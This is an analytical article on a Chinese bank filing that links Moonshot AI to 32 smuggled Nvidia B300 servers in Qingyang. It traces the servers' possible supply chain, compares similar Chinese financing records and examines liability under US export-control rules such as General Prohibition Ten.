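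Later that month, Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, issued a blunter denial than Moonshot, which had said "currently" rather than "never" about Lingmeixin. Reuters had examined registry records of servers at a large Shanghai data centre, in a story relayed by China Money Network. A Tencent spokesperson said that the company had never owned or operated the project, and that its name and trademarks had previously appeared without its authorisation. The spokesperson added that Tencent had "never entered into or otherwise had any commercial relationship" with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities have investigated over restricted Nvidia chips.

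Tencent's complaint makes it more plausible that people in the data-centre business use well-known names without permission. But the complaint was not about a loan that relied on Tencent's payments. Tencent had also announced a partnership with the local district government in 2020 to develop the centre, and it owns about 10 percent of the developer, a stake it describes as a gaming investment. So a company may complain that others misused its name and still have had real dealings with the project. Tencent's case is not evidence of what Lingmeixin did.

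### An intermediary between the two companies

Moonshot may have bought computing time from a cloud company that rented the servers from Lingmeixin. Moonshot would then have had no business relationship with Lingmeixin and no reason to know about the loan. This arrangement would also resemble how Moonshot gets other computing power. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Moonshot had to link eight-chip Blackwell servers in several data centres to train Kimi K3 because its suppliers didn't have enough of them.

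The filings don't fit well with the idea that Moonshot rented the servers through a cloud company. According to HK01, Moonshot's main operating company signed the service contract whose income Lingmeixin pledged. If a cloud company had stood in between, it would have owed Lingmeixin the rent, and the bank should have named it instead. A bank that traced the contracts from the servers to the final user would have seen the cloud company's role.

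One possible explanation is that the bank named the final user because it was better known, and described the contracts carelessly. Another is that the cloud company signed with Moonshot first and later transferred the contract to Lingmeixin. But Moonshot would normally have learned of the transfer, if only because it had to know whom to pay, and it would then have had a business relationship with Lingmeixin after all.

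### A deal that ended or never started

In this version, Moonshot agreed in August to rent the servers, and the agreement lapsed before November. The servers may have arrived late or failed their tests, or Moonshot may have decided that using B300s inside China was too risky for a company about to go public. The bank could still have registered the future rent in good faith. It would normally have checked the conditions for starting the rental and waited for proof of delivery before counting on the rent.

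In that case, everything Moonshot said could be literally true, including the word "currently". Nobody would have had to forge a contract, and the bank's description of the customer would have been correct at the time of writing.

The timing is awkward, though, because the bank should have amended the entry once the facts changed, yet the name stayed until Bloomberg asked about it. The bank may have been slow to act until the questions reminded it. It's also possible that the deal ended because of the questions, in which case Moonshot may have used the servers for up to three months, and "currently" would fit just as well.

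The August agreement is more likely to have been real than invented, mainly because the bank had its own money at stake and a duty to check. Moonshot's failure to deny the service contract is weaker evidence that the agreement was real. It is much harder to judge whether the agreement was still in force on 3 November. The explanation that it had ended or never started is slightly preferable because it requires the fewest people to have lied.

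### Records that would decide between them

Four kinds of record could separate these explanations. The table gives what one would expect to find in each case.

| Record | Real contract, cleaned-up record | Name used without authority | Intermediary | Ended or never started |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service contract | Moonshot's genuine seal, no end date before November | A forged seal, or no contract | Another company as Lingmeixin's customer | A genuine seal, with a termination notice or unmet conditions |
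| Payments to Lingmeixin | Regular rent from Moonshot | Nothing from Moonshot | Rent from the intermediary | Nothing, a deposit, or rent that stopped |
| Bank's confirmation of the receivable | Signed by Moonshot | Forged or missing | Signed by the intermediary, or missing | Signed by Moonshot, or missing |
| Usage logs | Moonshot's work from delivery onwards | Other users, or none | Moonshot's work under the intermediary's account | No work by Moonshot, or work that stopped |

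Payment records would be the most useful evidence because they are hard to fake, since the payer's bank and the recipient's bank each keep a copy. They could still miss a rental, because a large advance payment could leave no monthly rent to find and an affiliate's payment might not carry Moonshot's name.

The contract would show what the two companies agreed, but not whether the servers ever ran. Usage logs would show that, if the data centre kept them and investigators could match an account to the company behind it. A genuine confirmation from Moonshot to the bank would rule out forgery and contradict Moonshot's claim that it knew nothing about the loan. A missing confirmation would prove little, since the bank may not have asked for one.

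## Tracing the servers to their source

To find out how the servers got to western China, an investigator has to trace them back from one owner to the next, because rent payments and usage logs would show only whether Moonshot used them. The public evidence covers the last two owners, Lingmeixin and the firm that sold to it, but does not extend back to Super Micro.

### The site and the owner

According to the filings, the servers are in Qingyang, but the press accounts name neither the data centre nor the company that runs it. Lingmeixin is a Beijing company and may well pay somebody else to house and power the machines. Such a host would normally have delivery notes and know which rack each server is in. Without an address, an outsider has little chance of finding the servers.

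The date of the entry is another reason for caution. The bank registered the servers two days after agreeing to finance their purchase, so they may still have been on their way, in which case Qingyang was only where Lingmeixin planned to put them.

Little is public about how Lingmeixin, a drone distributor, came to own AI servers. Its Chinese name, which HK01 gives in full, ends in *xin*, the usual word for a computer chip. Many Chinese technology companies use that character in their names, so it is only weak evidence that Lingmeixin had plans beyond drones.

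A report that Lingmeixin lists aerospace groups under US sanctions as partners has little support. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI rented Nvidia’s top chips in China, Bloomberg reports* (2026) cites the company's website only for the drone business, and neither HK01 nor Bangkokbiznews mentions such partners. Even a genuine list of partners would be advertising. It might indicate whom Lingmeixin deals with, but it wouldn't show where the servers came from.

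### The seller, and the gap behind it

The drinks merchant that sold Lingmeixin the servers deals in Maotai, a Chinese spirit, among other things, and is new to AI, according to The Next Web. Accounts tie the seller to Beijing Chunju Technology, but it is unclear whether Chunju or a subsidiary made the sale. The most detailed article on the seller's business doesn't name the seller.

Anyone tracing the servers further back needs to know whether the parent or the subsidiary was involved, because the two companies have separate contracts, invoices and customs records. The sales invoice would show which one it was, and Beijing Zhongguancun Bank should have a copy if it followed the regulators' guidance.

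A drinks merchant would be a strange source of AI servers in an ordinary market, but the trade in restricted chips has attracted all sorts of people. World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍* lists gold traders, former bitcoin miners and owners of beauty salons among them. One broker flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen after a tip about B300s for sale and found 40 or 50 people waiting in a lobby. Everyone he asked turned out to be a middleman. The seller's background is therefore weak evidence that the deal was a sham, and better evidence that the seller got the servers from another trader.

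The documents don't show how the drinks company got the servers. If Super Micro is right that it did no business with the companies in the August purchase, and if those companies include the drinks company, the servers must have gone through at least one other buyer, and possibly several. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, explains that such equipment often passes through several intermediaries, including local distributors, before anyone installs it. In many smuggling cases, the first sale was to a buyer in a place without restrictions.

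The servers entered China somewhere in this gap. The drinks company may have imported them, or it may have bought them from someone already in China, in which case it need not have dealt with a foreign supplier. Investigators would most like to identify the importer, but nobody has publicly done so.

Nobody could have stockpiled B300s before the US restricted them, as Chinese companies did with some older Nvidia chips, because Blackwell chips have needed a licence for China from the start. Either somebody obtained a licence or the servers were diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that their export permission didn't cover. Diversion is much more likely. Industry sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* called the grey market a key supply channel for these servers, and a licensed importer would have had little reason to sell through a drinks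 company.

### What Nvidia and Super Micro denied

Nvidia denies that the companies in the August purchase are its customers. The denial is probably true, but it does little to show where the servers came from. Nvidia mostly sells its data-centre chips to server makers such as Super Micro, so many lawful owners of B300 servers have never been its direct customers.

A relationship with Nvidia also doesn't show that a company's hardware is lawful. Two of the Chinese companies whose financing records appear below had some kind of partner status with Nvidia, directly or through a joint venture. If Lingmeixin had no such relationship, Nvidia probably had no occasion to vet it. The statement therefore suggests that Nvidia knew little about the company, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether Lingmeixin has the chips.

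Super Micro's denial that it did business with these companies has the same limits. As reported, the company didn't dispute that it had built the machines, and it didn't say who bought them. It may not have been able to, because it has sold far more than 32 servers of this kind and would need to know which ones Bloomberg meant. HK01 reports that Super Micro also said it is committed to obeying US laws on exports and re-exports (shipments of American goods from one foreign country to another).

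### The remark about "previous cases"

Press coverage also attributes to Nvidia a statement that the machines "appear to be the SuperMicro servers from previous cases". This statement is less well documented than the denial, since HK01, The Next Web and Bangkokbiznews all report only the denial. Both could be true, because servers from an old smuggling case could now belong to companies that have never dealt with Nvidia.

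If Nvidia is right about the previous cases, the servers are real and not something Lingmeixin invented to get a loan. They would also have left the lawful supply chain before August, in an episode that Nvidia or the authorities already knew about. A licence would then be very unlikely, because a licensed shipment would hardly have become a "case". This is a large concession from Nvidia, which, according to The Straits Times, insisted for years that there was no black market for its products.

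The remark is also convenient for Nvidia, because an earlier, known leak is less embarrassing than a new one. In another case, described below, Nvidia said its own checks had led to prosecutions of "would-be smugglers". But if servers from a prosecuted case are now running in Qingyang, the smugglers in that case did get at least those machines into China.

It is unclear which cases Nvidia meant by "previous cases". The obvious candidate is the US prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others over smuggled Super Micro servers, but a Taiwanese case fits the type of chip better. World Journal reports that prosecutors in Taiwan accuse a group of sending 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers at a profit of about $21 million, or about $284,000 a server. It doesn't name the manufacturer. The value in Lingmeixin's filing is about $1.5 million a server above the American price,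 so if any of those 74 machines reached Qingyang, later sellers took most of the mark-up.

Nothing public connects either case to Lingmeixin's servers. Nvidia would need serial numbers to establish the connection, and its use of the word "appear" suggests that it inferred the link from the make and type of server. That inference is weak because there are so many diverted machines in China that a Super Micro server there could come from a case prosecutors know about or from one nobody has discovered. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which compared production with known installations and made checks in the supply chain, estimates that hundreds of thousands of AI chips have entered China. The 256 chips in Qingyang would be at most about 0.1% of these.

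The number of servers doesn't help either, because batches of 32 are common. Two of the other Chinese records below also contain one.

The remark is best treated as a lead. It makes diversion somewhat more likely, because Nvidia knows its supply chain well and had some reason not to admit diversion. But it doesn't identify the first buyer or prove that these servers feature in a particular prosecution.

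### What other Chinese filings identify

Lingmeixin's loan is one of several Chinese financing deals in which reporters have found signs of restricted hardware. The records differ greatly in how precisely they describe the machines, which makes them a useful comparison for the Moonshot filing.

The vaguest records belong to Century Litong, a company that leases out powerful servers and is an Nvidia preferred cloud partner. Reuters found five leasing agreements from May to December 2024, according to China Money Network. They cover up to 512 servers with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan (about $200 million). Four of the agreements place the equipment at the Yangtze River Delta project, the Shanghai data centre that Tencent denied owning. Reuters added that the records don't show whether the servers contained chips barred from export to China, or when and how they arrived.

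One of the agreements describes 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 chips, and gives their total computing power as "989 PFLOPs" (petaflops), about 0.97 petaflops a chip. Nvidia rates both the H100 and the H200 at about 0.989 petaflops in a number format common in AI training, so whoever filled in the form may have multiplied that rating by 1,000 instead of 1,024.

The chips were therefore probably from the Hopper generation, but their computing power isn't evidence that anyone broke the rules. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same rating, and Nvidia could lawfully sell it there until late 2023. A related company's loan in April 2026 is even harder to interpret. The company pledged 252 "AI computing modules" to Ping An Bank for $70 million, and the documents don't include their location.

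Shanghai Kezhan borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm that belongs to a Shanghai government agency. Its filings described a GB200 server, which uses Blackwell chips, and 32 servers with H200 chips, all at the same Shanghai site. The H200 servers' model names began with a prefix that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte uses, but the filings gave no serial numbers, so Bloomberg could not trace individual machines.

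In Kezhan's case, Bloomberg also had a customs record, which is rare in this trade. In May 2025, Kezhan received a shipment worth $11 million that had flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The product code was for computing servers, and the price was $264,108 a unit, which is in the range for servers with Hopper chips. The record isn't conclusive, because the written description of the goods doesn't match the code. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units rather than the 32 H200 servers in the filing, so one can't assume they were the same servers. Still, the record gives a date, a route and an importer, which Lingmeixin's trail lacks.

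Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, offered servers as collateral and sent redacted invoices to a credit agency. Most of the invoices described the machines generically, but Bloomberg found two, from May and June 2025, with exact model names. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* puts the total at almost 300 servers worth $92 million, although the numbers it gives for the two models add up to 308.

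The model names let Bloomberg work out what chips the servers could contain:

- The 276 Super Micro machines were of a model that supports Nvidia's H100 and H200.
- The 32 Dell machines could hold the H100, H200 or H20, or chips from AMD or Intel.

All of these servers needed a US licence for export to China at the time. They were unlikely to be old stock, because the US had restricted chips of this class in 2022, before Super Micro and Dell first shipped these models.

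The invoices are weaker evidence of the servers' origin, because they record a sale from Sharetronic to its own subsidiary in Shenzhen. The outside supplier remains unknown. Sharetronic said that all its equipment came through lawful channels and that it had no business relationship with Super Micro, but refused to name its source. Dell said it had "no record of the alleged sales". Dell may well be right about its own records, but it could still have sold the servers to somebody who passed them on.

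Shanghai Shuoyao's filing is the most precise. *Blackwell rack found at Alice Huang-linked Shanghai site, Bloomberg reports* (Stan, 2026) describes how Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack, a cabinet with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips from the same family as the B300, for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The documents, dated November 2026, contain the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered it into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matches Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72.

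Bloomberg then asked Gigabyte who had first bought the rack and when, but Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. So even this filing does not show how the rack reached China. Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed, which Washington blacklisted in November, and calls this ordinary commercial cooperation. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the rack to Shanghai, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

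If the Shuoyao rack could reach Shanghai, size is no reason to doubt that the 32 ordinary servers in the Moonshot filing are in Qingyang. A GB300 rack like Shuoyao's is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Its arrival would also count against a claim once made by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle.

### Where the Moonshot filing ranks

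The table puts the five sets of records in order, from the most to the least precise about the hardware.

| Company | Hardware details in the records | What they identify | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai Shuoyao | Serial number | One particular rack, its maker and its model | First buyer and route |
| Sharetronic | Makers, exact models and numbers of servers | H100 or H200 chips in the Super Micro machines; one of several controlled chips in the Dell ones | Serial numbers and outside supplier |
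| Shanghai Kezhan | Chip types, 32 H200 servers, a Gigabyte prefix and a named site | The type of chip and the likely maker | Serial numbers and first buyer |
| Lingmeixin | Super Micro as maker, B300 chips, 32 servers and a city | The type of chip and the maker | Exact model, serial numbers, data centre and first buyer |
| Century Litong | Numbers of servers and chips, computing power and a site for most | Probably the generation of chip | Maker, model and type of chip |

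Lingmeixin's filing ranks fourth, close to Kezhan's, though the order depends on the question. For establishing whether the servers contain a restricted chip, Lingmeixin's filing is better than Sharetronic's invoices because it names the B300 outright, while a reader of the invoices has to work out the chip from a specification sheet. But an exact model name, like that in the invoices, is easier to test, because a reader can look it up and see whether the machine can hold the chips in question. Given only "Super Micro server with B300 chips", a reader can check only that Super Micro makes such servers.

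The original entry may contain more detail than the press accounts report. If it had included serial numbers, Bloomberg would very likely have used them, since its reporters traced the Shuoyao rack by serial number and published the result only 17 days after the Moonshot story.

These records all cover only equipment that somebody used to raise money, so smuggled servers that a company bought with cash would not appear in them.

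### What a serial number, a sales record and an inspection would add

A serial number distinguishes one server from all the other Super Micro servers with B300 chips. If Lingmeixin's 32 numbers became public, Super Micro could check whether it had made those machines and whether they had left the factory with B300s. Prosecutors could compare the numbers with their own lists, which would quickly confirm or refute Nvidia's remark about previous cases. Other lenders could check whether anyone had pledged the same servers twice.

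Bloomberg's database search proved that Gigabyte had built a rack with Shuoyao's number, but the filing is the only evidence that the rack was in Shanghai. Somebody could copy a genuine number from another machine's label or an old invoice into a false loan application.

The manufacturer's sales record should show who first bought the servers, when, at what price and where they were delivered. If Super Micro had shipped the 32 servers to a customer in Malaysia, for example, investigators could ask that customer to produce them or explain where they went. The record might also show that the servers came from several batches with different first buyers, which would suggest that a trader had collected them on the grey market.

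Neither Super Micro nor other manufacturers have published such a record. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep customers' names private, so a refusal isn't a sign of guilt. But US authorities, unlike reporters, can demand documents from an American company. Lingmeixin's machines may therefore be easier to trace than Shuoyao's rack, which a Taiwanese company built, if somebody first obtains the numbers.

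An inspector in the data centre could check whether there are 32 servers and whether they are switched on, read the numbers on the cases, and query the machines to find out which chips are installed and what numbers those chips carry. Neither of these records can establish those facts. The query matters because an owner can replace a server's case or its chips separately.

A list of the servers' serial numbers would be the most useful thing to get next, and it may already exist. If Beijing Zhongguancun Bank sent someone to inspect the servers before it paid out 200 million yuan, that person very probably wrote the numbers down.

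## Deciding whether the deal broke US or Chinese law

One can judge whether somebody broke US law even though nobody has publicly named the importer. *Part 736* of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security maintains, lists five facts that determine a person's duties: what the item is, where it goes, who will use it, for what purpose, and certain supporting conduct such as financing. The loan filings identify the item and the destination, the two facts that matter most here.

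### The control threshold and the B300's score

US rules single out AI chips mainly by their total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several number formats, the format with the highest result counts.

The threshold is 4,800, a little below the score of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020. BIS introduced it in October 2023 to replace a more complicated test, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Some chips below 4,800 also need a licence because they pack a lot of computing into a small area, but that rule makes no difference for a chip as fast as the B300.

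Nvidia publishes speeds for a board with eight B300s, so the speed of one chip is an eighth of the published figure. Most of the published speeds are also "sparse", meaning they assume that the chip can skip some of the calculations because they involve zeros. The rule uses the slower, "dense" speeds, which for most formats are half the sparse ones. According to its *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025), Super Micro builds its B300 servers around this board.

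| Number format | Dense speed of eight chips (petaflops) | Speed of one chip (trillion operations a second) | Bits | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP4 | 108 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |
| FP8 | 36 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| FP16 | 18 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 |

The B300 scores 54,000, about 11 times the threshold. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives the same FP4 speed for a single chip. Even the lower results are 7.5 times the threshold, so the chip exceeds it whichever number format is used.

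Dealing in whole servers rather than separate chips would not help the traders, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists servers containing advanced computing chips among the controlled items.

The result doesn't depend much on whether the filings name the right model, either. An H200 performs about 989 trillion FP16 operations a second and scores roughly 15,800, so H200 servers mislabelled as B300s would still have needed a licence.

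### Why the 2026 easing doesn't help

In January 2026 the US relaxed its policy on exporting some of these chips to China, but exporters still need a licence. For the H200 and similar chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse a licence, with a case-by-case review.

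To qualify, a chip must have both a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory. NVIDIA's *DGX B300* (2025) lists 64 terabytes a second for eight chips, or 8,000 gigabytes a second each, so the B300 exceeds the bandwidth limit by nearly a quarter. Its performance score is 2.6 times the limit.

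The easing also applies only to exports from the United States, and its conditions are hard to reconcile with a sale through a drinks merchant. An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. The exporter must certify that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half its shipments to US customers. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users in China. If the servers reached Qingyang from a third country, BIS would have presumed denial even for H200s.

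### How US rules reach chips from Taiwan

The US requires a licence to export chips in this class from the US, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) confirms all three requirements for several groups of countries, including Group D:5, to which China belongs. BIS defines a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user, so a sale between two companies in Beijing can need a US licence even if the chips stay in China.

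The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and Super Micro has factories in several countries. The servers may never have been in the US at all. Part 736 has rules for each case:

- If the servers are of US origin, sending them on from one foreign country to another requires a licence wherever a direct export would have.
- If they are foreign-made but contain more than a small share of controlled US parts, the same goes for them.
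- If they or their chips are the "direct product" of certain US technology, software or equipment, they fall under the rules wherever the factory is.

The direct-product rule matters most for a chip made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) explains that the rule can cover even chips designed by Chinese companies, because the designers probably used American software or the factory used machines derived from American technology. The rule applies more clearly to the B300, which Nvidia designs in the US. An investigator can therefore tell that the servers fall under US rules without finding out where Super Micro assembled them.

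US rules require the same things even if one thinks the US has no business regulating a sale between two Chinese companies in China. The Chinese government takes that view of many American controls, and its objection matters for whether Washington can enforce its rules.

People in Washington disagreed in mid-2026 about how far the licence requirement went. Profit's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026), a short version of a Bloomberg story, says officials feared that companies such as Alibaba could have bought Blackwell servers legally in most countries outside China. The doubt arose because the government had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce a broader, worldwide set of chip rules. But even the most lenient reading of the requirement concerned purchases outside China, so it doesn't apply to servers delivered to Gansu.

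### Whether anybody had a licence

As Stan notes, Bloomberg could not confirm a licence. BIS doesn't publish individual licences, so outsiders can't settle the matter by searching a list.

A licence is still very unlikely, partly because applications face a presumption of denial. The denials by Nvidia and Super Micro also suggest there was no licence, since the supplier in a lawful sale of this size would normally know the buyer.

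Even if someone had a licence, it might not cover what happened to the servers afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines a licence as authority for "an export, reexport, or other regulated activity", so it authorises a transaction and doesn't stay with the chip permanently. A licence to ship 32 servers to one company in China wouldn't normally allow that company to transfer them to a drinks merchant.

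If the 32 servers are in Qingyang and contain B300s, which the registry entry alone doesn't prove, then somebody almost certainly broke US law. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the licence requirement for these chips is a matter of strict liability, so a person who ships them without a licence breaks the law even if they didn't know they needed one.

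### General Prohibition Ten

Strict liability covers those who ship or transfer the servers. The relevant rule for everyone else in the deal is General Prohibition Ten, at section 736.2(b)(10) of the regulations. It bars anyone who knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with an item from selling, buying, ordering, financing, storing, using, lending out, transporting or servicing that item. Part 736 provides no licence exceptions for this prohibition.

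The rule may also explain why Nvidia stressed that it gives these companies no service or support, since Nvidia would itself risk a breach if it knowingly repaired diverted servers. It may have wanted to distance itself from an embarrassment as well.

The prohibition's wording does not limit it to Americans. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, a section written for old cases involving Libya, restates the rule and adds that it covers "a non-U.S. Third Party". Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* likewise interprets the 2025 guidance as barring both US and non-US persons from using or financing the chips it concerns.

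### What a person has to know

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. The definition reproduced by Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, includes being certain of a fact, but also "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists. Investigators may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

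BIS has leaned on this definition in its recent work on AI chips. The law firm analysis Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) points out that all three documents the agency issued on 13 May 2025 turn on it. In one of them, BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", and lists warning signs of diversion. Several would fit this deal:

- a customer with no history of buying advanced chips before October 2022;
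- parties whose normal business gives them no reason to handle large numbers of AI servers;
- an unknown installation address.

These signs are meant for exporters checking their customers, so they don't apply directly to a Chinese renter checking its supplier. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's general guidance on the knowledge standard, people should look for any abnormal circumstances in a transaction, and it is abnormal for a drone distributor to have $65 million of Nvidia servers.

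A party to this deal would know of the violation only if it realised that the chips were B300s, that bringing them to China required a US licence, and that there probably wasn't one. The loan papers named the chips, and by August 2026 the restriction was common knowledge in the Chinese computing trade. Export controls had also raised the price, which makes it harder for a buyer to plead ignorance, because someone who pays that premium probably knows about the controls.

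Since January 2026 some Nvidia chips could reach China legally, and a lender or trader without technical knowledge might have thought the B300 was one of them, particularly if the seller produced import papers. This would be a believable defence for the bank but a poor one for a company that trains AI models.

### What BIS wrote about using chips

The most relevant official text about merely using a chip is BIS's 2025 guidance on General Prohibition Ten, which covers Huawei chips rather than Nvidia's. BIS warned that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could break the rule, because somebody had probably needed a licence during the design or production of those chips and hadn't obtained one. It advised anyone who wants to use such a chip to first ask the supplier to confirm that the necessary authorisation exists. Penalties can include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

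This presumption covers only advanced chips from Chinese companies, so for the B300 the US government would have to prove knowledge in the usual way. But BIS also noted that the prohibition applies to "other items subject to the EAR including boards, servers, or assemblies" when a person knows of a violation. The same reasoning applies to the B300, which is if anything a simpler case, because a B300 in Gansu must have crossed a border, whereas with an Ascend chip one has to guess what happened in a factory.

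The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026, confirmed that sales to companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever those companies operate. It added that, until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. Hogan Lovells takes this to suggest that such use wouldn't trigger General Prohibition Ten.

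Lingmeixin and Moonshot probably could not rely on that relief. The agency was clearing up a doubt about Chinese-owned sites outside China, and there had been no such doubt about sites in China. The relief covers "ongoing" use by operators whose activities otherwise comply with the regulations. Lingmeixin bought its servers more than two months later.

### The exporter and the resellers

The first sale could have been lawful, even though the servers later went to China, if Super Micro or a distributor sold them to a company in, say, Malaysia that had no Chinese parent, and the seller had no reason to expect diversion. If the seller shipped them directly to China, it broke the licence rule regardless of what it knew. If it sold them abroad while ignoring signs that the buyer would send them on to China, it may have breached General Prohibition Ten. Nothing public shows which of these happened,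 or that Nvidia or Super Micro committed any violation.

The case against whoever brought the servers into China is much stronger, because doing so required a licence and strict liability applies. But investigators are further from being able to bring this case than any other, since they would first have to identify the importer.

The drinks merchant may be that importer. If it instead bought the servers inside China, its sale to Lingmeixin could still count as a transfer within the country. This is disputable, because the definition requires a change of end use or end user, and a trader holding stock for resale isn't obviously an end user. General Prohibition Ten would cover the sale either way if the merchant knew that the servers had been imported unlawfully.

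### Lingmeixin, its host and the bank

Lingmeixin bought the servers, presumably has them stored, and according to the filings rents them out. General Prohibition Ten lists all three acts. Renting the servers to Moonshot may also have been an unlicensed transfer, because it gave the servers a new end user. Investigators would mainly need to establish what the seller told Lingmeixin about the servers' origin. A buyer spending this much would normally ask, and if Lingmeixin didn't, an investigator could treat that as deliberate avoidance.

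The company that runs the data centre has less legal exposure. It houses and perhaps services the machines, but many hosts rent out space and power without asking where the equipment came from. If its technicians installed the servers, they almost certainly knew the model, but they may have known nothing about licences.

Beijing Zhongguancun Bank financed the purchase, and the prohibition lists "finance" among the banned acts. The bank's legal position depends on what its loan file shows it knew. If it checked the customs declarations, as Chinese regulators advise, it may have learned how the servers entered the country. Lending 200 million yuan against foreign servers without asking for a customs declaration would suggest either carelessness or deliberate avoidance of the facts, and only deliberate avoidance would count as knowledge.

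The bank can fairly argue that Chinese banking rules don't require it to check for American export licences. That makes the bank's knowledge harder to prove than that of Lingmeixin, which was buying the servers for its own business.

### Whether a mere renter is in the clear

Moonshot's best legal argument would be that it neither exported nor owned the servers. On this view, the licence rule applies to moving chips, and a company that rents computing time is buying a service. For years, the US government knowingly let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad.

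The argument that Moonshot only rented the servers works against the licence requirement, because someone else would have carried out any unlicensed import or transfer. But General Prohibition Ten covers "use" directly, regardless of who owns the servers, and according to the note in the filings, Moonshot has a right of use.

A lawyer could still argue that the operator of a server uses it, and that the customer only receives the results. This argument is persuasive when the customer sends questions to a chatbot without knowing which machine processes them, but much less so when the customer rents 32 whole servers identified in the contract, installs its own software and decides what they run. The contract isn't public, so it is unclear how much control Moonshot would have had.

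Moonshot could also argue that it never logged in. That would answer a charge of "use", but the prohibition also covers ordering, and section 764.2(e), which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces alongside it, forbids negotiations to facilitate any of the listed acts. A contract that lapsed before the servers were ready could therefore still expose Moonshot to liability, although few prosecutors would want to start with such a case.

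Moonshot's legal position would be worse if it asked Lingmeixin to find B300s for it, because it would then be part of the reason the servers changed hands. Section 764.2(d) makes it a violation to act in concert with others to bring about a breach. No public evidence shows that Moonshot made such a request, and the servers may already have been in China.

Moonshot has a weak case for claiming ignorance. Its engineers would see which chips they had as soon as they connected to the machines. On 22 July, 13 days before Lingmeixin signed its loan contracts, the White House accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia hardware. After that, a careful company would have asked any supplier in China for proof of a licence. Moonshot could defend itself by showing that it asked and received false papers.

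A renter can break the rules, but Moonshot may not have. If the company signed the contract knowing that it was for B300s in Qingyang, it probably breached General Prohibition Ten. If somebody else used its name, it breached nothing. If it bought capacity through a cloud company, the answer depends on whether it knew where the servers were. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would also have to prove that Moonshot acted wilfully.

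### The same chips in Osaka or Sydney

Tencent's use of Nvidia chips abroad is a useful comparison. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, relaying the Financial Times in December 2025, reports that Tencent used B200 chips near Osaka through a Tokyo intermediary. The chips belonged to the Japanese company Datasection, which had about 15,000 Blackwell chips largely reserved for Tencent. Datasection was also planning a site in Sydney, where the first 10,000 B300s would cost $521 million.

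That is roughly 40 times as many B300s as in Qingyang, for a Chinese company larger than Moonshot. ServerNews calls the strategy legal. The participants said they complied with all applicable laws, and Datasection said the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips.

The Tencent and Qingyang cases differ legally in how the chips were delivered. The chips Tencent used went to Japan and Australia, to an owner without a Chinese parent, so delivering them didn't require breaking the licence rule. Because no violation was attached to those chips, General Prohibition Ten did not apply, and Tencent's use of them was lawful. In Qingyang, somebody had almost certainly brought the machines in illegally.

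Renting chips outside China could still involve a breach of US export rules in August 2026. Chips that a foreign data centre had obtained by deception would pose the same legal problem as those in Gansu. If Moonshot had set up a subsidiary in Malaysia to buy B300s, the sale would have needed a US licence because Moonshot has its headquarters in China. Under BIS guidance from 2025, supplying chips to train models for Chinese customers could also require a licence if the supplier knew that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

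Outside those cases, Moonshot could have lawfully rented B300s abroad that August, three months before the US government moved to restrict large deals of this kind. Datasection evidently expected such a change, since its contracts let it withdraw if US rules changed. Having a lawful option doesn't prove that Moonshot avoided the unlawful one, especially when capacity was so short, but it makes it harder to say that the company had no choice.

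### The position under Chinese law

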